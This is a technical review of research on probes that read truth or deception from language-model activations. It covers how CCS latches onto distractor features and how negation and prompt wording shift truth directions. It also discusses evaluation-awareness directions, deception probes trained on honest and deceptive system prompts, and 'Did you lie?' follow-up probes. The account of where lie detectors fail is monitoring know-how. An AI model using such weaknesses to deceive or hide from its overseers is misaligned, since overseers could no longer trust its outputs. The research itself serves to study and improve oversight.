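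Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, h could be 1 if a question has more than ten words and 0 if it doesn't, with the probe outputting p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has zero loss, although it detects only whether the question has more than ten words.

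Their second theorem starts from an existing probe and any other way of labelling the questions. Wherever the probe disagrees with the new labels, replace each output with one minus itself, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The prediction flips from 0.85 to 0.15. The loss doesn't change, as long as the confidence term treats outputs near 1 and outputs near 0 alike, which it does in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use. (For the original loss, swapping the two outputs has the same effect, as the first two rows of the loss table show.)

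These proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can't express every property, and training might still favour truth, so experiments are needed to tell which feature training finds in practice.

### Random words, Alice and the professor

Farquhar and colleagues planted distracting features in the prompts and checked what the probes learned. They used three models, the largest being Chinchilla-70B, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each test. Burns and colleagues had kept only the lowest-loss run out of ten, but this doesn't guarantee a probe that tracks truth, because a probe that tracks a distractor can also have a low loss.

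The first test added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". On Chinchilla, CCS accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model tuned to follow instructions, was less affected, although some of its CCS probes also learned the random word.

In the second test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated her opinion, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment, though T5-FLAN-XXL showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probe may just detect whether the two words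 match. That would again be s·d, with Alice's opinion as d. This explanation fits the results as well as the claim that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes, and it assumes less.

A third test did not state Alice's opinion but included solved examples in which she gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. This result is the least secure because PCA mostly kept the correct topic, T5-FLAN-XXL was unaffected, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three other models.

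The last test varied only the instructions before questions designed to provoke common misconceptions. One version told the model to take each question literally and avoid popular myths, and another presented the same advice as instructions to a Professor Smith. Both raised accuracy on Chinchilla. In a similar test by Laurito and colleagues on Mistral-7B, CCS scored 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with the professor. A supervised probe, refitted for each prompt, scored 81% with all three, so the wording mainly changed what CCS found without labels rather than how well a probe with labels could read the truth.

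### Many probes, and a sensitive last token

Nine months before that critique, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reanalysed CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, which suggests that CCS finds something the tasks share.

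Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because each probe is scored using whichever of its two possible labellings is more accurate. Burns replied that CCS was still much better, because going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth.

Roger also trained a series of probes, each with a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, so CCS hadn't found a unique direction for truth. On UnifiedQA, ablating the first CCS direction reduced the accuracy of new CCS probes from 92% to 91%. Ablating the difference in means between true and false texts reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. A CCS direction is therefore a poor choice for an ablation experiment, because the model could keep nearly all of the information and the researcher might conclude that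 the model doesn't use that information.

In the test most relevant to prompt format, Roger added a short suffix after the answer, so that the last token was no longer "Yes" or "No". A full stop made no difference. After "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:", CCS did much worse on GPT-J's last layer, although a supervised probe on the same activations still worked. Eight layers earlier, CCS was much less sensitive to the suffix, and it performed about as well as on the last layer when there was no suffix. UnifiedQA's encoder did not have this problem. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of a next-token predictor mostly keeps what helps predict the next token. If so, truth is easy to find there when that token depends on whether the answer was right. Otherwise, it is safer to look in earlier layers.

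### Repairing the normalisation

Laurito and colleagues changed the normalisation step. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster these averages, and then normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. Averaging cancels everything that flips between "Yes" and "No", including truth, so the clusters form around what the two texts share, such as the word "banana". Within the banana cluster, d is always +1, so the unwanted combination s·d equals s. It is now a constant offset between the "Yes" and "No" activations, and subtracting each group's average removes it.

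The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, with accuracy measured against the true sentiment of the review.

| Distraction | Supervised probe | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 94% | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | 85% | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% |

The repair recovers much of the lost accuracy, except for PCA in the Alice test. It has almost no effect on the differences between the plain, literal and professor prompts, where there is no distracting feature to remove. The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer, which Laurito and colleagues think holds in practice but should be checked. This assumption might fail in the yes/no format, because if the model has already worked out the answer by the end of the question, that information could be present whether "Yes" or "No"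 follows. The clusters could then form around the correct answer, and normalising within them would remove the information about truth along with the offset.

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) changed the loss to one based on the midpoint of each pair of activations and the displacement between them, and reported higher test accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues note that the new probes' outputs cluster around 0.5, so they are hard to interpret as probabilities of truth.

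### Later work with the method

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms of the loss separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS worked well. Accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, which expresses the logical rule behind the method, and between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term. They found that the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. This fits the earlier observation that CCS and PCA make similar predictions, and it suggests that CCS depends more on the contrast pairs than on the logical rule.

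Their replacement needs no random starting point. For a direction v, it multiplies the scores v·x+ and v·x− of each pair and adds up the products. A pair whose scores have opposite signs contributes a negative product, so the best direction is the one with the most negative total. Solving this as an eigenvalue problem gives that direction and a ranked list of alternatives. The method matches CCS's accuracy wherever CCS is stable, and the list shows whether the contrast pairs isolate one feature or several.

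Each question in the COPA dataset asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, with "1" or "2" as the answer. Two directions stood out. The top direction separated pleasant options ("His guests were gracious") from unpleasant ones ("His guests went hungry") and was close to chance at predicting the correct answer. The second was right 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run. Farquhar and colleagues had acknowledged that their random words were artificial, but sentiment had the same effect in COPA, where it occurs naturally.

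By 2025, newer methods had overtaken CCS at getting correct answers without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used CCS as a baseline, choosing its best layer and the better of the two labellings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, CCS scored 63.0% and the paper's own method scored 90.9%. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, they scored 67.0% and 77.0%.

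The newer methods still pick up prominent features other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several of them on LIAR, a dataset with labels for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt specified factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes made predictions that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. Lampinen and colleagues found that the text before a question also affects CCS, which usually beat chance on questions asked alone but did worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation that preceded them.

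Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use CCS to check whether a model's representations are consistent. They pair a harmful claim about a group with a harmless counterpart, often its negation, and follow each with both "Yes" and "No". One of their measures, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. For example, "Yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88 for the two claims, with "No" scores of 0.15 and 0.12, give an index of 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 ≈ 0.77. "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14, with "No" scores of 0.08 and 0.86, give an index of about 0.20.

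This test detects a probe that accepts "Yes" after every claim. But when the two claims differ only by the word "not", a probe could get a perfect score by matching the answer word to the presence of "not", regardless of what the sentence means. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", and scores fell for the models that had separated harmful from harmless claims well. This suggests that the probes weren't responding to just any inserted token, but they could still have been responding to the word "not" itself.

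## How negation and added questions change a truth probe

The word "not" also causes trouble for probes trained on labelled statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that small neural networks trained on statements about some subjects could classify statements about a new subject, such as animals or inventions, as true or false. Few of those statements contained a negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for the 60-layer LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three of the model's last nine layers.

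| Subject | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score roughly 50%. If a probe ignored "not" and only detected whether the parts of a statement, such as "earth" and "orbit the sun", belong together, it would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the affirmative version right. An accuracy of 81% on affirmative statements would then become 19% on negated ones. The actual accuracy on negated statements was 37%, between 19% and chance, which suggests that the probes for scientific facts were partly reversed.

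For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the affirmative version of every test statement, along with negated statements about the other subject. The new probes still did poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones, though they acknowledged that more negations in the training data would probably give better probes.

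### A general direction and one that ignores "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (*Truth is Universal*, 2024) explained the failure with two directions. They took six sets of affirmative statements, on subjects such as cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and made a negated version of each by adding "not". They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each bare statement and stored the activation at its last token in layer 12, where the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart.

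Let t_A be half the difference between the average activations for true and false affirmative statements, and let t_N be the same for negated statements. If the model encoded truth identically in both, t_A and t_N would be equal. Where they differ, we can split them into a shared part and a part that changes sign:

t_G = ½(t_A + t_N)

t_P = ½(t_A − t_N)

The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. It follows that t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P. With τ for the truth of a statement (+1 or −1) and p for its polarity, one formula covers every case:

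activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that set of statements. Bürger and colleagues fit t_G and t_P to all the statements at once by least squares, which gives the same result when the sets are balanced.

The formula predicts when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. If the probe points along t_A, the gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

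t_A·t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so the result depends on which direction is longer. If t_G = (3, 0) and t_P = (0, 4), then t_A = (3, 4), t_N = (3, −4) and the product is 9 − 16 = −7. The probe ranks negated statements in reverse. If t_G had length 4 and t_P length 3, the product would be +7 and the probe would rank them correctly. With equal lengths the product is 0, and the probe can't tell true from false negated statements.

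Bürger and colleagues found that, in layer 12, t_A separated true from false statements well when they were affirmative, but not accurately when they were negated. The general direction t_G separated both kinds, with an AUROC of 0.98. On subjects left out of training, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The researchers found similar pairs of directions in five other models.

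In the signs used earlier for the Paris examples, truth is τ = f·p, where f stands for whether the city is in the named country. Multiplying by p again gives τ·p = f, because p² = 1. So t_P tracks whether Paris and France belong together, with or without "not" in the sentence. It doesn't simply detect the word "not", since μ already absorbs any constant difference between affirmative and negated sets.

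True and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along t_G but not along t_P. Bürger and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents them as neither affirmative nor negated. Another possibility is that two numbers aren't associated the way a city and its country are, so the model has no such association to represent.

A probe can also use features other than these two directions. When Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other subjects. This suggests that some features correlate with truth only within one subject, and a probe trained only on cities can pick them up.

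A direction can rank true and false statements perfectly and still give wrong labels if the threshold is off. In one test, Bürger and colleagues' classifier made about 200 errors on city statements, all of them false statements it labeled true, even though t_G ranked the city statements perfectly. The classifier also used a direction that detects negation, so it could use different thresholds for affirmative and negated statements, but the thresholds it learned from other subjects didn't fit the city statements.

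### The balance changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer per model, while Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless stated otherwise.

| Task | Example, shortened in places | Layers where a probe for the task starts to work well |
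|---|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France. | early to middle |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. | late |
| F5 | Of these six cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece. | late |
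| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | late |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | late |

Probes trained on F0 were almost perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards. On F1, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they scored nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. But in the middle layers, they classified F1 well.

The two directions explain this change. In layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.10. If the directions are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, and the cosine similarity of t_A and t_N would be (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or about −0.58. A probe for affirmative statements should therefore score false negated statements higher than true ones. In layer 12 the shares were equal, at about 0.33 each, so the probe should score near chance on negated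 statements. Bürger and colleagues saw this in the same layer of a closely related model. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share.

A natural interpretation is that the early layers match "Paris" with "France", and later layers account for "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions in layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. An early-layer probe that scores perfectly on affirmative facts may be detecting only the association between the city and the country.

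This doesn't explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because their probes read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, far past the middle. They also used a different model, more varied statements and a non-linear probe that could fit quirks of its training data more easily. Any of these differences could have caused the failures, and the experiments don't show which did.

Negation is also easier for a probe than counting. On F4, a probe trained on the same task reached an AUROC of only 0.82 in layer 25, and a probe trained on F3 scored 0.57. F3 doesn't require counting, because it is enough to check that both cities are in the country. When Poulis and colleagues varied the number of cities in the list, most of the drop in performance appeared once there were three.

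All six factual tasks use the locations of cities. A probe trained on F0 could therefore succeed on F1 or F2 partly because of the city-specific features that Bürger and colleagues found. Transfer from arithmetic to cities is stronger evidence for a shared direction, because those features can't help a probe trained on arithmetic.

### Asking whether the statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues then compared the bare statements with their "Is the following correct?" prompt. For that prompt, they applied the probe at the colon after "Answer" instead of at the statement's full stop.

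Probes trained on the question prompts could still separate true statements from false ones in most tasks. For some tasks, especially F3, they started to work in later layers than probes trained on bare statements, and sometimes their best score was lower. The two probes for the same task also pointed in different directions. They were nearly orthogonal for F0 to F2, and more similar in the last layers for the counting and arithmetic tasks.

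Unstable fitting alone could produce a low cosine similarity. *From Behavior to Mechanism* found that fitting a regression separately on two halves of the same data can give two quite different directions. Instability is unlikely to be the main cause here, because it should also have lowered the similarity between probes for differently worded instructions, which was high.

Two orthogonal probes can still both separate true statements from false ones. If true activations differ from false ones by (1, 1), probes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) will both score true statements higher. Poulis and colleagues therefore also tested transfer directly. They trained probes on bare statements and applied them unchanged to the question prompts.

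- **F0 and F1:** the AUROC dropped sharply in some layers but not in others.
- **F3 to F5:** the loss was large throughout.
- **A1 to A3:** the probes got worse but did not collapse. The largest drop was for A1 in layer 12, where the probe scored only about 0.65 on bare statements.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the statements, so the extra text can't have caused these losses by shifting every score by the same amount. The question must have changed how the statements differ from one another along the probe's direction.

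Adding a question also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, with bare statements, a probe trained on A1 averaged 0.96 on F0–F2, while a probe trained on A2 transferred weakly. When both training and testing used a prompt with an instruction, the averages were 1.0 for A1 and 0.96 for A2. Transfer to the counting tasks F4 and F5 stayed low. In the Gemma models, transfer improved most clearly from F3–F5 to F0–F2, so the effect of a question on transfer depends on the model family.

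The improvement might mean that a question makes the model represent truth more uniformly, but it could also come from the answer format. The correct answer to "Is the following correct?" is "yes" for a true sum, a true statement about a city and a true negated statement, so a probe that detects an upcoming "yes" would transfer between all of them. None of the nine tasks separates truth from a "yes" answer.

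### The last token, the word "Answer" and the extra text

The two prompts differ in their last token, their length and whether they include a question, so Poulis and colleagues tested several control prompts. The table compares probes trained on those control prompts with probes trained on bare statements.

| Prompt | Where the probe reads | Similarity to the bare-statement probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? [statement] Answer: | final colon | low, near 0 for simple facts |
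| Is the following correct? [statement] Answer. | full stop after "Answer" | almost the same as with the colon |
| Is the following correct? [statement] | full stop of the statement | high |
| Green table running bright. [statement] Answer: | final colon | low in most layers, but higher than with a question |
| Read the following sentence. [statement] Answer: | final colon | low in most layers, but higher than with a question |

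Changing the colon to a full stop made almost no difference, so the punctuation mark isn't the cause. Removing "Answer" brought the direction back close to the original, even though the question still came before the statement and the model could use it. The question alone therefore has little effect on the direction at the statement's own full stop.

Unrelated text followed by "Answer:" also moved the probe's direction, though less than a question did. Adding a question improved transfer between tasks, but with these prompts transfer looked similar to that for bare statements.

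These results fit the earlier finding by Marks and Tegmark that a statement's full stop and the end of a prompt carry different information. At the full stop, the model may store whether the statement is true, and after "Answer:" it prepares a reply. If so, the question and bare-statement probes may differ mainly because only the question probe picks up the answer the model is about to give. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) reports that ending every conversation with the same phrase improved transfer to long conversations.

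Poulis and colleagues also varied the answer words. In one prompt, they asked "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" In another, they asked whether the model was able to evaluate the statement "according to its truthfulness", which they describe as asking for "Yes" or "No". Probes trained on these prompts were closely aligned with each other and with the "Is the following correct?" probe. This suggests that the probes don't detect only the word "Yes", but they may still detect an affirmative verdict, whether the model expresses it as "Yes" or "TRUE".

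The yes/no version would be more informative if we knew how the models answered. The literal answer to "Are you able to evaluate the following statement...?" is "yes" even when the statement is false. If the models answered it that way, the answer word would no longer vary with truth, and the alignment of the probes would be evidence against the answer-word explanation. If they instead answered the implied question of whether the statement is true, "Yes" would still correlate with truth. Poulis and colleagues did not study the models' outputs, so their experiments don't distinguish these cases.

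### How much of a probe's score belongs to its prompt

The comparisons so far vary the prompt a few ways at a time. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) varies it systematically, but for a different concept, evaluation awareness, which is a model's sense that it is being tested. Noël wrote six instructions that describe a test, such as a monitored trial, and six that describe ordinary use, such as a private chat, then paired each test instruction with each ordinary one to make 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël put the same task text after both instructions and used the difference in means as the probe direction.

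The scores came from separate prompts labelled as testing or deployment. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Much more came from the interaction between model and prompt, which means that different prompts ranked the models differently. For example, suppose model A scores 0.1 with one prompt and 0.3 with another, while model B scores 0.3 and 0.1. Both models average 0.2 and so do both prompts, so all of the variance is interaction. A researcher who used only one prompt would still report a clear difference between the models.

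The correlation between score and model size also depended on the pair of instructions, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same pair on separate halves of the items. Using more items therefore can't fix the problem. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine pairs of instructions, even if the real differences between models are as large as published scores suggest.

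The 0.8% figure does not hold generally, since Noël found 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, another model family. The share of variance also depends on how much the models differ, because similar models would account for little of it even with a perfect probe.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, ran a similar analysis on 2,000 deception probes. They gave the model the same factual statements under two system prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They trained each probe to identify which prompt preceded a statement, and left out the end of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the completed statement was true. They then measured each probe's AUROC in separating honest from deceptive responses in other scenarios. The table shows how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

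| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts used in training | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The small share of variance explained by layers doesn't contradict Poulis and colleagues. Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, so they missed the early layers, where truth probes behave very differently. This narrow range limited how much variance the choice of layer could explain.

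The 70% shows only that performance depends on the training prompts. Natarajan and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements, but it would also be high if each probe had learned some other feature of its prompts, such as a role or a style, that suited some tests better than others. With the default prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies, worse than chance, and it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one example, the default probe flagged a truthful yes/no answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about outright lying did not.

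Both variance analyses apply only partly to truth probes. Noël points out that researchers build truthfulness directions with the same difference in means and have just as much freedom in choosing the prompt. But in both analyses, the two classes have different prompts, so any difference in wording becomes part of the direction. A truth probe like the one Poulis and colleagues used has the same prompt in both classes but different statements. Anything the prompt adds equally to every activation cancels out, so the prompt can matter only by changing how true and false statements differ.

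Noël's score also treats a perfectly reversed probe as perfect, because it measures how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction. A layer 7 truth probe that gets every negated statement wrong would receive the maximum score. The direction of the error matters for a truth probe, and the share of variance due to the prompt could be larger or smaller than in either study. To measure that share, researchers would need to pair every statement with each of many prompts and score the probes with ordinary AUROC. The controls by Poulis and colleagues suggest that the result would depend heavily on how many of the prompts end in "Answer:".

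## Using a statement probe on questions and conversations

A language model might pick a letter in a multiple-choice test, name a town in reply to a trivia question or make a claim halfway through a conversation. People rarely use one to produce isolated statements such as "Paris is in France", so a truth probe trained on such statements would be much more useful if it also worked in these other formats without retraining. It can fail because the new format shifts all its scores by the same amount, which leaves its threshold in the wrong place, or because true and false answers now differ along another direction.

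### Logical combinations, exam questions and trivia

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements collected by Bürger and colleagues. The probes used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

They first trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negated ones. The table shows how many of the six topics the probes beat chance on.

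| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, but a weaker model might just develop one after the layer they read. Poulis and colleagues found that, within a single model, transfer to negated statements went from reversed in earlier layers to good in later ones.

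Their probes also beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", but a probe can do this without combining the two claims. Suppose a probe uses only the second claim in statements like "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain". If the false statements are split equally among those where only the first claim is false, only the second is false, or both are false, the probe ranks two thirds of them correctly and does no better than chance on the rest, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

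The results on questions are more impressive. From MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, the researchers took 50 questions per subject and gave Llama-3.1-8B each question with a correct and an incorrect answer letter. The statement probes beat chance and generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, perhaps because a model of this size can't answer many of the questions, which makes the labels noisy. No training statement contained a question or an answer letter, so the probes can't have learned to detect a particular answer word.

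In another version, five solved examples came before each question. The probes did about equally well whether all five were correct or the last three were wrong. This suggests they respond to the final answer rather than to the correctness of the surrounding text. But the test may be weak, because two right and three wrong examples set no clear pattern for the model to follow. The probes also read layer 12 of 32, and Bao and colleagues cite earlier work in which false examples had little effect on early layers.

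The effect of the answer format also varied by model. For yes/no questions about a passage, listing "Yes" and "No" as options generally helped the probes on Llama-3.1-8B but hurt them on Mistral-7B.

Finally, they used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55.29% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of the accepted answers were correct. Out of 1,000 answers, the probe would accept about 803, of which 514 would be correct, and reject about 197, of which 39 would be correct.

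| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the probe | 514 | 288 |
| Rejected by the probe | 39 | 159 |

The probe's rejections are much more informative than its acceptances. Four in five of the answers it rejects are wrong, but it also accepts almost two thirds of the wrong answers. Its threshold was set on statements and is too lenient here.

### Statements inside a chat

Chat models receive their input in a template, with special markers around each turn. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) checked whether a probe trained on raw text still works on templated input. The probe scored close to the ceiling of about 0.98 on unseen statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The template changed the offset but not the direction, so the study compares differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

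*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports less encouraging results. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions such as whether the Earth is a globe, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as "a staunch flat-earther". The model had to answer in a short sentence, not just "yes" or "no". The researchers compared three probes, the first of which was trained on bare statements. The second was trained on the same statements placed in the assistant's turn of a chat, with activations read at the marker that ends the turn. The third probe's training data also included another topic and yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The table shows the probes' AUROCs.

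| Test | Bare statements | Chat statements | Chat statements plus instructed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer after its own system prompt | 0.628 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| Both answers after the character's prompt | 0.607 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Context makes the false answer likelier | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct answer breaks a formatting rule | 0.070 | 0.105 | 1.000 |

A shift in offset between system prompts can't explain the first probe's low scores, because its AUROC was just as low when both answers followed the same prompt. The results may differ from the role-play study's because that study put simple statements into a chat template, while here the truth of an answer often depends on the question before it. The chat probe did much better, but it differed from the first in both template and token, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

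The third row is good evidence that the probes aren't simply detecting likely text. In the last row, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's turn contains either "(13)" or "[11]". Both statement probes almost always scored the false answer that followed the instruction higher. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* attributes this to a confusion of truth with following instructions. But the two answers in that example also end in different brackets, so a probe applied to the last token could be reacting to the bracket.

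The format can change how strongly a model seems to believe a claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied truth probes to models with false facts implanted through the prompt or by training on synthetic documents. The probes scored the implanted facts as strongly true in multiple-choice questions but only moderately true in chat transcripts.

### When the false claim comes earlier

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens turned 5,202 true and false statements into conversations in which the assistant makes the claim. The short conversations end with the claim, and the longer ones continue with unrelated small talk. The probe always reads the last token. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B, each time on a topic they left out of the probe's training data.

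| Training format | Test format | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Short conversation | good |
| Bare statement | Longer conversation | very poor |
| Short conversation | Longer conversation | poor |
| Short conversation + question about lies | Longer conversation + same question | much better |
| Short conversation + request to count letters | Longer conversation + same request | better than with no closing phrase |

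They call the question about lies a key phrase. It asks the model to judge whether the conversation contains any lies. They suggest that small talk weakens the last token's attention to the earlier claim, and that the question directs attention back to that claim.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the control prompt, a request to count letters, also improved transfer without directing the model towards truth. The request gives every conversation the same ending, so the probe reads the same token after the same words in training and testing. Part of the gain therefore comes from standardising where the probe reads.

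Asking about lies helped more than asking about letters, so the content of the phrase matters too. Asking about lies may lead the model to carry information about the claim forward to the last token. But the probe might also be detecting the answer the model is about to give, as with the correctness questions that Poulis and colleagues used. To test this, one version of the prompt could ask whether the conversation contains a lie and another whether everything in it is true, which would reverse the answer. Training a probe on one version and testing it on the other would show how much it relies on that answer.

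The improved results come from probes trained on conversations that already include the phrase, so they don't show that the remedy fixes the original statement probe. They show that short and long conversations share a direction when they end with the same phrase, but that direction may differ from the one for bare statements.

The longer conversations didn't erase any earlier information either, because later tokens can't affect earlier activations. A probe that reads at the end of the claim should therefore give the same score however much small talk follows. The closing phrase is useful mainly when the locations of the claims aren't known in advance.

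Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before training and testing. This removes any shift in offset, but computing the average requires a collection of similar conversations. Someone checking a single conversation would first have to estimate the offset.

### Asking "Did you lie?"

Another approach is to ask the model about its own previous message and read the activation on its "yes" or "no". To train such a probe, *Did you lie?* instructed models to answer questions about cities honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The researchers discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed. They tested the probe on trivia answers, with different instructions to lie or be honest.

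They tried three versions of the follow-up question on 30 models and trained a separate probe for each. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies labeled as lies and the share of honest answers labeled as honest.

| Model | "Did you lie in the last message?" | "Were you being honest with that response?" | "Was the answer you just gave truthful?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 models | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
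| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The question about lying was the sole winner on half of the models. The medians were similar, even though "yes" admits a lie in the first version and denies it in the other two. But each wording had its own probe, so the similarity doesn't show that the probes found one direction for lying that doesn't depend on the wording.

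To see why, let **t** be the change in the activation when the model has lied instead of answering honestly, and **a** the change when it replies "yes" instead of "no". Suppose that honest models always answer the follow-up correctly and lying models confess half the time. After "Did you lie?", 50% of the lying cases and none of the honest ones have a "yes". After "Were you being honest?", the figures are 50% and 100%. The differences in means, lying minus honest, are then

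"Did you lie?": **t** + 0.5**a**

"Were you being honest?": **t** − 0.5**a**

If **t** = (1, 0) and **a** = (0, 4), the two probes are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each separates the average lie from the average honest answer equally well under its own wording. But their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so the first probe would rank the averages in reverse under the second wording. Probes can therefore score equally well after retraining and still depend heavily on the answer word.

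To find out, the researchers would have to train a probe on one wording and test it, unchanged, on another. Success would be evidence for a shared direction, but failure wouldn't rule one out. In the example, a probe along **t** alone works for both wordings, and training on both would find that probe because the answer components cancel. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. Some probes transferred badly between types of honesty, with an AUROC as low as 0.28, yet a probe trained on all the types did well on each.

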